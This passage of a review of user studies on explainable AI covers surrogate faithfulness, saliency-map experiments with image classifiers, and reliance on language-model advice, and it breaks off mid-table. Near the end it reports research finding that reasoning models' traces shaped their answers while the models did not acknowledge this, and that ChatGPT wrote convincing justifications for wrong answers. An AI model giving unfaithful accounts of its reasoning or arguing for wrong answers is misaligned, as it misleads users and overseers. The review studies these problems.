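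The objection holds for the clearest success in the apartment experiments. Someone who sees two weights and a constant can work out the model's price exactly, and no comparable sum exists for a CNN. The objection is weaker for the failure with eight weights. Those participants could also have worked out the exact price, but they did worse than people who had to go by examples. So people may not do the arithmetic when there is a lot of it, even if prediction requires nothing else.

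Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured this more directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to run models on given inputs and to work out how a prediction would change after a small change to the input. All the models were of kinds researchers usually consider interpretable. People were less accurate on these tasks when a model needed more operations to reach its output. The models on Ma's list of complex types need vastly more operations than a person can carry out, so nobody would attempt the same tasks with them. A person given a post-hoc explanation has a different task, which is to form a rough idea of the model's usual behavior from a summary.

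Röber and colleagues' results suggest that this task is harder to help with, since none of their explanations improved people's predictions of the random forest. But the apartment experiments differed in procedure as well as in the complexity of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left the weights on the screen while people guessed, whereas Röber and colleagues showed the explanation only after each guess, so their participants had to remember what they had learned and apply it to another house. A fairer comparison would use the same procedure for a readable model and an unreadable one.

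A little evidence comes from research that varied the model. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, a subject the participants knew something about. Explanations of how much each feature contributed did well on more of the researchers' criteria than other types did, whatever the model's complexity. This suggests that some findings carry over between models when the data is a table with named columns. The experiment doesn't show whether they carry over for images, graphs or sequences of actions, where the form of the explanation changes along with the model.

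Findings about reliance are more likely to carry over to complex models than findings about simulation. In the first apartment experiment, half of the people who had a model saw only its inputs and the price it predicted, not its weights, so they couldn't tell whether it was linear or a deep network. Like those who saw the weights, they did better with a model on ordinary apartments and worse on the unusual one, and that pattern doesn't depend on the model being linear. However, a linear model is unusually regular, so people can learn roughly how it behaves from ten examples, while a deep network may treat two similar-looking cases differently.

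### What an imperfect surrogate costs

Ma names two obstacles to studying complex models with ordinary users. The first is faithfulness, meaning how closely a surrogate matches the model it stands in for. Someone who understands the surrogate perfectly will still be wrong about the model wherever the two differ.

A short calculation gives the size of the loss. Suppose that a model sorts cases into two classes and that a surrogate agrees with it on a share *f* of inputs. A user studies the surrogate and reproduces its answer with probability *a*, and is as likely to slip on inputs where surrogate and model agree as on inputs where they differ. The user can then predict the model correctly in two ways. Either the surrogate agrees with the model and the user reproduces it, which happens with probability *af*, or the surrogate is wrong about the model and the user makes a slip. With only two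 classes, that slip lands on the model's answer. Adding the two gives

accuracy = *af* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

With *a* = 0.9, accuracy is 0.90 when the surrogate always agrees with the model. When it agrees on 85% of inputs, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78.

| Surrogate's agreement with the model | User always reproduces the surrogate | User reproduces it 90% of the time | User reproduces it 70% of the time |
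|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

A coin toss would score 0.50, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.78 removes 30% of what the user had gained over guessing. In an experiment with a simple model, *f* is 1 because the explanation is the model, so the experiment can measure how well people read an explanation but not the loss from a surrogate's mistakes.

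The assumption about slips is strong. If *a* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.85, accuracy falls to 0.75 when every slip happens on an input where the surrogate is right about the model, and rises to 0.95 when every slip happens where the surrogate is wrong. The higher figure is possible when people overrule a surrogate that looks absurd and the model happens to agree with them. With more than two classes, a slip is less likely to land on the model's answer, so slips make up for fewer of the surrogate's errors.

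A surrogate can also agree closely with a model but explain little about it. If a bank's model approves 85% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 85% of the time. A user who learns this simple rule will predict the model's decisions with 85% accuracy without knowing why it refuses people. Researchers therefore need to compare users' accuracy with the score they would get by always giving the most common answer. They also need to check agreement on unusual inputs, because a surrogate that matches the model in most cases may still fail in the cases a user is worried about.

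People can sometimes do better at a task without a more faithful explanation. In a 2025 experiment with Kannada digits, Ford and Keane compared two ways of choosing training images to explain a CNN's answers. One group saw the images closest to the new digit, based on features taken from the network, and the other saw images typical of the predicted class. When the CNN was wrong, the group shown typical images rated its answers as less correct, at 2.49 out of 5 against 2.83. When it was right, the two groups' ratings were almost identical. Typical images made it easier to see that the digit did not belong to the predicted class, but people can see that without knowing how the network reached its answer.

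### How much expertise a fuller explanation takes

A more detailed surrogate can be more faithful to the model, but it is also harder to understand for ordinary users, whose lack of expertise is the other obstacle Ma identifies. Ma therefore calls for a balance between accuracy and ease of interpretation.

The formula shows how a surrogate's agreement with the model can conflict with how easily people follow it. If a small decision tree agrees with the model on 85% of inputs and users reproduce the tree's output 95% of the time, they predict the model correctly about 82% of the time. A larger tree might agree on 95% of inputs, but if users follow it correctly only 80% of the time because of its length, their accuracy falls to 77%. These figures are invented, but Slack and colleagues' results give reason to expect more mistakes with a longer tree. Researchers who measured only agreement with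 the model would choose the larger tree, and those who measured only ease of following would always choose the smallest.

Long explanations are a problem even when they contain no mathematics. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed people down and left them less satisfied. Adding detail may therefore require attention that users would not give in daily life.

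Lay people can also struggle with even simple mathematics. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated values such as house prices from similar cases, some of them with adjustments for the differences, and talked through their reasoning. Some less technical participants had trouble with the linear factors. One non-expert just checked that each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then accepted the system's price. That check would catch an adjustment with the wrong sign, but not one of the wrong size. In the apartment experiments, it would have wrongly flagged the negative weight for total rooms and missed the overpriced third bathroom, since an extra bathroom should add something to the price.

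Explanations of image models can be hard to understand because of the features they use as well as the amount of detail. The Oregon State team attached a small explanation network to a CNN to compress its internal signals into a few features, and reports that these reproduced the CNN's output almost perfectly, so *f* in the calculation above was close to 1. But the features did not always match anything a person would name. For downy woodpeckers, one feature picked out the red spot on the heads of males but a different area on females, which have no such spot. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* attributes this to networks packing several natural features into one internal signal. To follow a faithful account, a lay user would have to learn a category that has no ordinary name.

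Some researchers change the participant's task instead of the explanation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier tests had not shown definitively that explanations help people predict a model's output. In its study of text classifiers, participants could edit a document and see how the prediction and explanation changed. They then had to edit texts to make the model less confident. The task requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It also produces evidence that a fixed set of examples cannot, because participants can test their ideas about the model and find out when they are wrong.

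### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. She writes that explaining black boxes is likely to prolong bad practice and could do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, doubts that a high-stakes decision ever truly needs a black box. One of its examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced a government agency's air-quality index with a company's proprietary model. The paper contrasts such cases with low-stakes uses like online advertising.

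Where a readable model performs as well, using it, as Rudin proposes, removes the faithfulness obstacle completely. A refused borrower can receive the actual weights, so *f* is 1. Readable models also help people who audit them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw with the bathrooms by reading their own model. But participants who saw the same weights were worse at resisting the resulting error. A readable model must still be presented in a way that lay users can cope with, such as with fewer weights or a warning about unusual cases, and it must be tested on those users.

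Image models are harder to make interpretable, although Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. A person would learn nothing from a list of weights on individual pixels. Models that compare parts of a picture with typical examples are easier to follow, but Ford and Keane point out that they often assume a familiarity with the subject that non-experts lack. A person who can see which parts matched also still cannot see how the network judged them similar. Image recognition can be high-stakes, since about a third of the healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed worked with images.

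Long sequences of actions can be hard to predict even if every step is readable. Suppose an RL agent follows a decision tree so clear that a user predicts each action correctly 90% of the time, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of predicting ten actions in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so the user has to predict how the environment will change as well as what the agent will do. A user can understand a rule such as "retreat if damaged" and still be unable to say where the agent will be ten moves later, or what it gains by going there.

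## Prediction tests with image classifiers

Ma's complaint about missing studies applies least to CNNs. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the 2024 review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, lists at least 42 with lay participants, most of them from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 11 studies do not describe their participants, who were probably lay people too. Most of the 68 studies used a ResNet, VGG or Inception network. The reviews by Wells and Bednarz and by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found far fewer user studies for RL and GNNs, although the counts come from different searches.

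In the same review, 47 studies compared saliency maps with no explanation, with mixed results. In at least one condition, 26 studies found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. The counts overlap because a study with several conditions can count more than once.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Researchers have tested Grad-CAM more often than any other saliency method, in 39 of the 68 studies. It works on the network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small grids, often 7 by 7 cells. Each grid records where in the photo one learned filter responded strongly.

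To explain the score for "cat", Grad-CAM computes how much that score would rise if the value in a given cell rose slightly. This is the gradient that gives the method its name. Averaging the gradients over all the cells of grid *k* gives the grid a single weight, *w*_k, which is positive if the filter counts towards "cat" and negative if it counts against. With *A*_k as the value of grid *k* at a particular cell, the heat at that cell is

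heat = max(0, Σ *w*_k × *A*_k)

The last step is to enlarge the result to the size of the photo and colour it in.

Suppose there are only two filters, one that responds to pointed ears, with a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to grass, with a weight of −0.2. At a cell over the animal's head, the grids hold 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At a cell over the lawn they hold 0 and 3, which gives −0.6, and Grad-CAM replaces this with zero. The viewer sees a bright head on a dark lawn but cannot tell that the grass counted against "cat", or whether the network reacted to the shape of the ears, their colour or the fur around them. Each map is for one class, so the same photo has a different map for "dog".

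Alqaraawi and colleagues used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until every pixel has a share. In their maps, red pixels support the class and blue pixels count against it. They had also tried LIME, but most pilot participants preferred LRP because its maps follow the outlines of objects.

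### Predicting a network's answers on cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran their experiment online with 64 people. They retrained the VGG16 network to detect 20 kinds of object. They deliberately did not maximize its performance, because they wanted to see whether people could learn its limitations as well as its strengths.

Participants had to predict whether the network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photos, seven per animal. For each animal, the network correctly found it in three photos, missed it in two, and reported it in two where it was absent. With each new photo, participants saw 12 similar training photos and the network's answers for them. Half of the participants also saw an LRP map next to each of these examples. Independently, half saw the network's scores for its ten most likely classes. Nobody saw a map of the photo they had to predict, so they had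 to apply what they had learned from the examples. Each correct answer earned £0.50.

People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, against 55.1% for people without. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction across 14 photos. Showing the scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores affected how confident people were.

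Even the higher figure is poor, because anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The network classified ten of the 14 photos as containing the animal. Participants could have guessed from the examples that "yes" would usually be right, since the network had classified nine of every 12 that way.

Participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's answers when it was right, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the cases where it missed an animal. They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photos. The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher figures for the two types of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the participants who saw maps. If so, nearly all of the maps' benefit came from photos that the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions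 about types of error, partly because it included no photos in which the network correctly reported nothing.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map could mark on or around the animal, compared with 54.6% without maps. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often, than people without them.

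Noticing legs was of limited use for predicting the network's output on the next photo, where the legs might be at another angle or out of sight. A map also does not show how far the score would fall if the legs were missing. Properties of the whole photo, such as contrast or lighting, can influence the score too, but a map cannot highlight them in any one place and may draw attention away from them. When the network had missed an animal, the map was usually almost blank.

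Alqaraawi and colleagues required participants to have a technical background and did not control for knowledge of machine learning, so the participants were not strictly lay users. People without that background might have found the task even harder.

### When knowing the right answer is enough

With most photo classifiers, participants can do well on a prediction test by recognizing what is in each photo, a problem the apartment experiments did not have. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a participant who always names the true label will predict its output with 95% accuracy. The participant needs no explanation to do this, so the score doesn't show whether they understand the model. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* warns that high human accuracy and high network accuracy can coincide in this way without a causal connection.

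The problem is easiest to see with two classes. Let *p* be the share of photos the classifier gets right and *h* the share that the participant can label correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a participant who simply labels the photos will match the classifier with probability

*hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *h* = 1, this is 0.95. If the experimenter picks photos so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, *p* is 0.5 and the result is 0.50 for any *h*, so labelling the photos is no better than tossing a coin. The result is also 0.50 for any *p* when *h* is 0.5, which is why other experimenters use categories that lay people cannot tell apart, such as similar species of bird.

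Alqaraawi and colleagues included so many photos the network had misclassified that a participant who labelled every photo correctly would have predicted only 43% of the network's answers. People in such an experiment see the network fail far more often than it would in use, so their willingness to believe it may not be typical.

Tests with unfamiliar categories have a different weakness because participants can learn the categories. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, from Oregon State, reports a test in which people without training in molecular biology sorted four categories of breast cancer cells. The researchers expected this to be hard, but after a brief learning period participants did almost as well as the networks, which left no room for explanations to improve their results. Five similar types of seagull were hard enough, and the team's explanations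 raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. The paper also suggests asking people to predict the outputs of several networks of different accuracy. Someone who just labels the photos would give the same answers for every network, so any ability to tell the networks apart must come from knowing something about them.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The largest of these prediction experiments used both remedies. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and kept about 240 in each of three tests after screening. Participants studied five photos with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. One group saw no explanations, six groups each saw maps from a different method, and another saw a placebo map that marked visually striking areas without using the network. Explanations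 appeared only with the photos people studied, because a map shown during the test might have given the answer away.

The first test used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. It misclassified half of the photos used. In the second, people had to tell apart leaves from two plant families, chosen because overall leaf shape does not distinguish them. The third used photos of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confused, and again half of its answers were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions in the final session.

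| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Placebo map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with huskies and wolves. When a map highlights the snow, people can learn that the classifier relies on snow and use this to predict its answer for the next photo. SmoothGrad, which averages maps from slightly altered copies of an image, was the only method that gave a significant improvement with both huskies and wolves and leaves. No method significantly improved results with foxes.

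The placebo map had little effect in the husky test, so the gains there are unlikely to come from just having a picture to look at. In the leaf test, the placebo group did slightly better than the group without explanations, so Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none does not hold across their tests.

The leaf result is harder to interpret than the husky result. Colin and colleagues did not balance the network's right and wrong answers in the leaf test because their participants were not botanists. But participants could still learn to recognise the two leaf families from the network's answers, which they saw while they studied. Explanations that pointed to the veins or the edge of a leaf may have sped up this learning. Anyone who learned to sort the leaves would predict an accurate network's answers well, even if they used different features from the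 network.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image a network used but not what it detected there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, people still need to know whether long ears or pointed ears count as evidence for a kit fox. To test this idea, the researchers computed how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. This fits the explanation, but with only three pairs of classes, another difference between the tests could account for the pattern.

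### Believing wrong predictions

A person using a bird app cares more about whether its answer is right than about how it would label another photo. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge whether an answer is right. Kim also led the interviews with users of the Merlin app. *HIVE* consists of 19 online experiments, each with 50 people from Mechanical Turk. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

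The experiments compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and can display it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes (typical parts of a species), and ProtoTree compares the photo with them one at a time along a decision tree. Most of the experiments used photos of 200 bird species. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

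In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions for the same photo, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first task and 25% in the second.

| Method | Believed the prediction when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Picked the correct one of four when the model was right |
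|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, they were nearly as likely to believe a wrong prediction as a right one. Seeing four explanations side by side helped when the model was right. When its top answer was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

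Kim and colleagues also asked some participants which of the four options the model had chosen. For BagNet, participants got only 50.4% right when the model was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though BagNet by design chooses the class with the most strongly coloured map. This was probably because the maps for the most likely species looked much alike.

People's ratings of their own understanding did not reflect these difficulties. They rated it 3.7 out of 5 after reading how the method worked and 3.8 after finishing the task. The rating dropped to 3.5 only after they saw their scores.

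HIVE cannot show how much the explanations changed people's beliefs, because no group judged the predictions without them. People may have believed wrong predictions partly out of a general tendency to say yes. Kim and colleagues reasoned that with the species names hidden, a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging. *How explainable AI affects human performance* argues similarly that, in the four-way task, a comparison with guessing is a weak test of a saliency map when the map is all that distinguishes the options.

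The two prototype methods were also tested in simplified form. Pilot participants found ProtoTree's full tree of 511 decisions overwhelming, so participants in the final study made only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity scores and sorts prototypes by class, which is not how many such models work. Colin and colleagues also criticise simplifying explanations for a test, because complexity is one of the things that makes an explanation hard to use. On that view, the full prototype methods might score even lower than the simplified versions did.

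Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without visual explanations. They asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photos correctly, and everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some people also saw a heatmap, and others the three most similar training photos from the predicted class. One type of heatmap was a placebo, made by a separate network that marks whatever object stands out. Some of the photos were adversarial, meaning they were altered very slightly to make the network fail.

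| Information shown with the label | Correct judgments, everyday objects | Correct judgments, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and placebo heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did no better than a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. Similar photos helped with everyday objects, where people could see, for instance, that a bird labelled as a lorikeet lacked a lorikeet's blue and orange pattern. The photos made performance worse with dogs, perhaps because the three photos often showed a breed that lay people could not tell from the right one.

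This set of photos contained many more classifier mistakes than usual. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the adversarial photos, weighting the rest to match the original collections. By this measure, people shown similar photos judged dog breed labels with 82.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 81.1% for a computer rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence. People shown heatmaps did worse than the rule. Whether an explanation helps can therefore depend on how many mistakes the experimenter includes.

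### Which tasks benefit

*How explainable AI affects human performance* compared results across 68 studies, so it could examine the effect of the task, which few single studies vary. Explanations helped most consistently with finding biases, as in the husky example. In two studies, people who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not fully reject the biased one. Professional developers also reported in interviews that they use the maps to spot when a model relies on the wrong features, though some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem.

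In two studies, maps also helped people learn to sort difficult categories. People who saw maps as feedback during learning were more accurate in a later test. Maps did not help people understand why a network confuses similar classes, and there was no convincing evidence that they help with naming everyday objects. Doctors who classified medical images usually did no better with maps than without, and neither did experts looking for mines in sonar images.

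The review found that maps helped people judge or predict the AI mostly on photos it got wrong, but helped people classify images themselves only when the AI was right. This is probably because, when the AI is wrong, a map can expose a bad strategy to someone looking for one, but misleads someone relying on it to find a tumour, for example.

These patterns come from only a few studies per task, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. The review also included studies regardless of quality. Its finding on biases has the best support because it comes from several experiments as well as interviews.

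Saliency maps work best for finding a bias that shows up in a particular part of the image, which is a job for developers or inspectors. A lay user, such as someone identifying a bird with a phone app, has one photo and one answer, and the evidence that a map helps them judge that answer is weak.

### Whether computed scores predict human results

Testing explanations on people is slow, so developers often rely on functional evaluation, which uses computed scores instead. The shortage of user studies would matter less if these scores predicted how useful an explanation is to people.

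Some scores measure whether a heatmap falls on the object. In one, the "pointing game", a heatmap passes if its brightest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Nguyen and colleagues correlated three such scores with how often people judged the network correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on photos of everyday objects. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on photos of dogs and for another heatmap method on both sets of photos. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between such scores and people's confidence in the model's predictions.

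The correlations may understate the true relationship, because Nguyen and colleagues guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of photo and explanation, and accuracy figures based on so few people are noisy. But there is also good reason to expect a weak relationship. A heatmap that highlights a dog shows that the network used that part of the photo, but the user still has to decide whether the predicted breed is right.

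Colin and colleagues examined a common faithfulness score, based on deleting the pixels that a map marks as most important. In their tests, methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and some of the best scorers were among the least useful. A developer therefore could not have used the deletion score to pick the most helpful method. The results don't establish that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, because the comparison covers only six methods and three tests, and no method helped in one of those tests.

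Faithfulness scores still have value, but an explanation must be both faithful and usable, and the deletion score measures only faithfulness. Only 14 of the 68 studies in the 2024 review compared human results with computed scores, and they typically found that the two diverged.

### Older networks and newer studies

VGG16, InceptionV1 and the ResNets date from 2014 and 2015, and the main experiments on them from 2020 and 2021. Many newer vision models use attention between image patches instead of convolutions, and some can also answer questions in words. The results on older networks are useful evidence of how people read heatmaps, but they cannot establish how well people predict current models, which may make fewer and different mistakes.

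*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) tested a newer kind of explanation with an older network, a ResNet50, which identified five easily confused species of wild bee. An entomologist named features such as "fuzzy orange", an image generator turned them into pictures, and the explanation showed users which features a photo shared with those pictures. A heatmap, by contrast, marks regions of a photo without naming the features in them. Eighty people took part, some with explanations and some with only the network's predictions, and the network was right on eight of the ten photos each person saw. Because the bees were unfamiliar, people could not use their own knowledge, but they could still score 80% by copying the network every time. For the photos the network got wrong, the researchers also chose cases in which the explanation supported the wrong species, which makes the test demanding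 for the explanations.

Ford and Keane's 2025 experiment with Kannada digits used both remedies for the accuracy problem, an unfamiliar script and a network that was wrong half the time. People who saw typical images of the predicted digit judged 70% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw the images closest to the new one, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system or satisfaction with it. Both rated explanations as less helpful when the network was wrong. Every participant saw one kind of example or the other, so the experiment did not test how people would have done with no explanation.

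## Decision experiments with language models

Language models are the deep networks that ordinary people now use most. They learn from large amounts of text and can classify or write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Researchers mostly study how people use them through decision experiments, in which participants answer questions or make choices with a model's help. The researchers measure how accurate participants' final answers are and how much they rely on the model. Following the model when it is wrong counts as over-reliance.

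### Reviews and law-school questions

People usually decide better with an accurate model's help, but the model might do better still on its own. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the model alone nearly always did better than people with its help. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people missed the true price by $331,000 on average without help and by $232,000 with the model, while the model alone missed it by $200,000.

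Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 reasoning questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The advice came from RoBERTa, a language model that picks an answer but does not write one. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. They learned after every item whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always copying RoBERTa.

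Everyone who had RoBERTa's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments themselves, including arguments for RoBERTa's wrong answers. These arguments had no connection to RoBERTa's calculation, so the LSAT results concern the effect of a plausible argument.

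In all three tasks, people who saw only RoBERTa's answer and confidence score did better than people or RoBERTa alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for RoBERTa and 82% for people without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further in any task. With highlighted words, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%.

For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when RoBERTa was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, people shown highlights did about 5% better on RoBERTa's mistakes. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and after seeing a few, participants may have learned to discount the advice.

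Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. One highlighted evidence for both answers whenever RoBERTa's confidence was low. The other used phrases picked by a researcher instead of by LIME. Neither made people significantly more accurate, although 53% of participants who saw the researcher's phrases called the explanations for beer reviews useful, compared with 38% of those who saw LIME's.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

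Kim, who also led the Merlin interviews and HIVE, ran a similar experiment with Vaughan and other colleagues using written chatbot answers, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They recruited participants on Prolific, a website for online studies, without excluding people with technical training, and analysed responses from 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three web links, both or neither. Participants did not know how accurate Theta was and never learned whether their own answers were right.

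One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

The second and third columns of the table give participants' accuracy. The last two columns combine these figures into participants' overall accuracy when the chatbot is right with probability *p*. This is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, where *r* is their accuracy when the chatbot is right and *w* is their accuracy when it is wrong.

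| What Theta showed | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong | Overall, *p* = 0.5 | Overall, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

An explanation alone raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Links alone therefore work best with a chatbot that is right half the time. But if people reacted the same way to a better chatbot, adding an explanation to the links would help once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time, because most of the answers it persuaded people to believe would be right. That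 assumption is untested, and Kim and colleagues note that current chatbots are right far more than 50% of the time.

The choice of questions probably makes people look more gullible than they are. With no explanation or links, participants accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers but only 67% of its right ones, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute rates.

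Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Part of this gap may be because careful people are more likely to click. The links in this experiment also led to real, mostly accurate pages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

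Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three of the twelve questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

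### When the model writes the explanation

People can read a chatbot's explanation without training, but they need some to read a heatmap or a table of weights. Text explanations therefore greatly reduce one of Ma's two obstacles, ordinary users' lack of expertise. The other obstacle remains: an explanation may not be faithful to the model, and fluent text makes this harder to notice.

Kim and colleagues define an explanation as text giving reasons why an answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave that answer. In their experiment, the researchers chose the answer Theta would give, then asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT justified right and wrong answers alike, in text that read much like its ordinary answers. These justifications had no connection to how Theta's answers were chosen, so participants could not learn from them how a language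 model arrives at an answer.

Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the step-by-step format of its answers to maths questions. The participants who rejected the idea most firmly knew a lot about language models.

Newer "reasoning" models write a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace is a more promising explanation than a justification written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether it does. The researchers inserted a hint into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, let the models continue, and compared the answers with those given without a hint, using 45,000 responses to 50 questions. As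 the title states, the traces affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this in their own accounts of how they reached those answers.

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of a model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to follow than summaries of them or explanations written afterwards. But a summary can drop or change the steps that mattered. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* proposes using a language model to put another system's explanation into words, which carries a similar risk.

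### Judging answers to exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an experiment on whether explanations from language models help people judge answers they cannot check themselves. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw, respectively, R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

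| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
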